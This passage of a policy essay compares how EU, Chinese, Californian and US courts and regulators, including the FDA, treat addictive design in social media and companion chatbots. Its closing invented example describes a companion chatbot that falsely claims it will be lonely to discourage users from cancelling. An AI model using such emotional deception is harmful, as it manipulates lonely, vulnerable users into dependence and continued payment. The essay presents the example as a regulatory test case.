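The European Commission enforces these duties, and in February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had breached them. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, which a product team might have reported as engagement. The Commission also thought TikTok's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss. It proposed changes to the basic design, such as disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective screen-time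 breaks. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

On 6 November, the European Commission issued preliminary findings about TikTok's "For You" feed. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which people who watch videos about sadness or body image are shown more and more of them. Users can press a "not interested" button, but the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on people's explicit preferences.

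This in effect favours stated preferences over revealed ones. That makes sense for someone who keeps watching videos they have asked not to see. It would help a teenager with an eating disorder less if she asks for more weight-loss videos, although she is among the people the Commission is most worried about.

The Commission has to show that TikTok assessed the risks inadequately or did too little about them, not that users are worse off than they would have been without the app. TikTok replied to the November findings by saying that it gives users "direct and intuitive control", as quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. Such control would be relevant evidence that its safeguards work, but a high satisfaction score alone would not be.

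In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) criticises the DSA for relying on platforms' own risk reports and leaving regulators to prove a breach without clear enough standards. She wants binding design rules and a requirement for companies to produce specific evidence that they comply. Her complaint that enforcement is slow is fair, since the TikTok investigation began in early 2024 and the findings on addictive design and the "For You" feed were still preliminary in mid-November 2026. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. But fixed design rules have a drawback, because a rule against autoplay applies equally to a feed that traps people and to a language course that plays the next lesson.

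### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace one of the EU's main consumer laws. The European Parliament and the member states still had to negotiate it before it could become law. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that this resembles an existing rule in the Digital Services Act (DSA) but would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would therefore cover a companion app that talks to its users privately, while the DSA's duties on large platforms probably don't.

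The proposed wording does not require significant harm, so an authority could act against a misleading cancellation page without showing that anybody's health had suffered. The baseline would be how consumers behave when nobody manipulates them. Satisfaction would again be irrelevant, because people may be happy with a purchase they were tricked into making.

The definition of a vulnerable consumer would also be broader than in Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, because it includes people in "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair their judgement. Severe loneliness after a bereavement might qualify, though ordinary loneliness might not. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities in general, but the article on advertising doesn't contain this ban.

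The proposal relies partly on user choice to deal with addictive features. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* reports that people would be able to turn off endless scrolling and autoplay. This respects those who enjoy the features, but Halpern's experiment with patients' care forms suggests that most people will keep whatever the default is. The Commission's own criticism of TikTok's screen-time tools supports the same conclusion. A better rule would leave the features off until a user turns them on, which would take a single tap.

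In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) think the proposal makes significant advances, but they leave open how well it would protect people dealing with AI agents. An assistant can steer someone over months of conversation without any one screen looking deceptive, so other rules may be easier to use against it than a rule about interfaces.

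### Companion chatbots in China and California

China has regulated dependence on chatbots more directly. Its rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. It also prohibited emotional manipulation that harms people's mental health and "emotional traps" that lead them into unreasonable decisions. The final rules may differ in some details.

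Under the draft, providers had to assess users' emotions and their degree of dependence, and intervene if they found signs of addiction. They had to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and couldn't obstruct anyone who wanted to leave an emotional companion. The draft also required a security assessment when a provider launched a human-like service, and again if the service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

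As a welfare criterion, this duty treats dependence as bad in itself, even if the user is satisfied and their health is no worse. That avoids having to prove significant harm. But a provider can't tell from its own users alone whether its product made them dependent, and the draft didn't ask for a comparison group. The duty also gives companies a reason to measure people's attachment in detail, and they could use those measurements to deepen it.

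California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026 and requires much less. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. They must also have a published protocol for dealing with suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

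An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards, which gambling machines also use to keep people playing. Legislators removed that requirement, and SB 243 as enacted has no test for dependence. An operator that gives the required notices and follows its protocol can therefore comply however attached its adult users become. If Cheng and colleagues' results with labelled advice are a guide, the notices may have little effect.

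### Addictive design in American courts

American courts have had to decide what social media companies owe people their products may already have harmed. In the first personal injury case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026 and awarded a 20-year-old woman $6 million. The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US* explains that these lawsuits challenge the design of the platforms rather than the content on them. The woman blamed more than a decade of non-stop use for her anxiety, depression and distorted body image, but a company that treated use as a revealed preference would have taken the same use as evidence that she was highly satisfied.

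The baseline in a negligence case is what would have happened to the plaintiff if the company had taken reasonable care, which nobody can observe. A randomised trial estimates an average effect and can't show whether a particular plaintiff would have become depressed anyway, so a jury has to judge from her history, expert testimony and the company's documents. The jury could find for her even if the platform does most people no harm.

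The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, and Meta appealed in July. The second Los Angeles test case produced no verdict. The two plaintiffs settled with TikTok and YouTube, and later with Meta, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Snap then settled during jury selection, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports.

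States have brought their own cases. In New Mexico, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta in March after finding that the company knew it was harming children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its apps. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment for young people, as CityNews' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook’s Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports. Meta said it would appeal. Paying for treatment makes sense if the harm persists after people stop using the product, because changing the product would no longer help them.

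Later that month, Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion to settle claims by nearly every state and territory. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, note that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement, which needed a judge's approval, includes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. They are more paternalistic than the limits in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, which adults set for themselves, but voluntary tools had attracted few teenagers. An internal document from the trial showed that 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, according to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*.

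NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) explains that if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, the default limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more. This resembles the plan that Bursztyn and colleagues put to students, in which everyone would leave TikTok together. If only one platform has a limit, teenagers may just switch to another. Limiting all of them could prevent this and also mean that teenagers miss out on less while offline.

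The settlement sets no general standard for other companies, and the Los Angeles verdict concerns one person, but both change what a company can expect to pay for ignoring evidence of harm. In November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok sued California to challenge a law that bars users under 16 from potentially addictive features.

### Evidence before sale

All these rules let a company put its product on the market without first showing an outside authority that people will be better off with it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reverses the burden of proof for most software intended to treat a mental illness. The maker has to show that the product is safe and effective enough for a stated use. (For most such apps, the correct legal term is clearance or authorisation rather than approval.)

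In 2024, the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app for adults with depression who are already taking antidepressants. Rejoyn isn't a chatbot, but the evidence for it shows how the process works. Researchers randomly assigned 386 people to Rejoyn or a sham app, and chose in advance to compare their scores on a standard depression scale after six weeks. Both groups improved, so without the sham group, the company could have credited its app with improvement that came from the passage of time, the attention people received or their expectation of getting better.

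The researchers in such a trial commit to a clinical outcome before seeing the results, so they can't replace it with user satisfaction or return visits if the depression scores are poor. Recalibration can still affect the outcome, because even a clinician's rating depends partly on what patients say about themselves.

In November 2025, the FDA asked its advisers how it should evaluate chatbots built on generative AI. It had not yet authorised one for mental health. The advisers considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe for depression, then variants such as one sold without a prescription. A single trial would be a weaker basis for approving a chatbot than a drug, because the chatbot's maker may change the model every few weeks. The FDA can authorise in advance a plan that states which changes the maker may make and how it will test them. After release, makers must report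 deaths and serious injuries to which their device may have contributed.

The FDA's system has two weaknesses that matter here. First, makers can often get clearance by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Small differences could then add up over successive clearances, as they do when a company compares each release only with the last. Second, regulation depends on intended use. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression needs FDA review, but one sold for companionship or everyday stress may not, even if the same people use both for the same reasons.

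General assistants have no single indication (the condition a product is meant to treat). People use them to write code, plan holidays and talk about their marriages. Requiring a separate trial for each use would be impossible. Measuring everything at once would be misleading, because with 20 independent outcomes and the usual 5% significance threshold, a product with no effect has a 64% chance of appearing to affect at least one.

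The more useful parts of the FDA's approach are a comparison group, outcomes chosen in advance and monitoring after release. A developer could name a handful of outcomes that a general assistant must not make noticeably worse, such as depression, time with friends and failed attempts to cut down. If the true effect on one of these outcomes is zero, the developer would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a harm larger than 0.05 standard deviations. To do the same for a vulnerable 2% of users, it would need about 314,000 people in each group, or a trial that specifically recruited those users. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run either trial.

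A trial that compares an app with a sham version shows whether the supposed active ingredient works, but not whether people are better off with the app than without it. In a trial of a companion chatbot, a colder version could serve as the sham, but some participants should have no chatbot at all.

### One companion under both tests

Suppose a company recruits 4,000 lonely adults and gives a companion chatbot to a random half of them for six months. Of those who receive it, 84% say they are satisfied. By the end, 16% of the chatbot group have tried and failed to cut down on time with chatbots, compared with 6% of the other group. Average depression scores are the same in both groups, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about ±0.06 standard deviations.

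Whenever a user says goodnight, the companion replies that it will be lonely until tomorrow. Nobody at the company believes this. In a second experiment, the company removes the message for half its users, and monthly cancellations rise from 5% to 7%. (All these figures are invented.)

| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | Evidence | Established? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | A false claim of loneliness that discourages people from leaving | Probably |
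| Material distortion of behaviour | Some people keep paying who would otherwise cancel | Probably, for those people |
| Impaired informed decision | Depends on whether they believe the message or can't resist it | Uncertain |
| Significant harm | More dependence, but no average change in depression | Not on this evidence alone |

An authority would probably struggle to prohibit the companion on this evidence. The guidelines mention unhealthy attachment as a possible serious harm, so the authority's case would be stronger if the dependent users had lost jobs or friends. Point (b) wouldn't help much, because it doesn't cover loneliness as such.

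If the company wanted to sell the companion as a treatment for depression, an FDA-style test would require it to prove benefit and would reject it. The trial found no benefit for depression, and the added dependence would count as a harm with no benefit to offset it. The same confidence interval helps the company under the other test, where an authority has to prove harm, because it shows no measurable effect on depression.

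The FDA-style refusal would mean only that the companion isn't a treatment for depression. People may reasonably value an evening at a comedy club, even though that isn't a treatment for depression either. If the company dropped the medical claim and sold the same companion as entertainment, it might no longer need the FDA's authorisation.

Removing the goodnight message would make a manipulation case much weaker but would not support the medical claim. If the companion substantially reduced depression, an FDA-style reviewer might accept some dependence as a side effect, even if the company kept the message. The proposed Digital Fairness Act could treat the message more strictly than either test, since an authority wouldn't have to prove significant harm.

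Neither test would work well if the companion caused rare but serious crises. Suppose 1% of lonely adults would have a crisis within six months anyway, and the companion raises this to 1.2%. On average, the trial would record about 20 crises in the group without the companion and 24 in the group with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a million users, the same increase would mean 2,000 extra crises. Detecting it reliably would take about 43,000 people in each group, so the company would have to keep a large comparison group without the companion after the launch.
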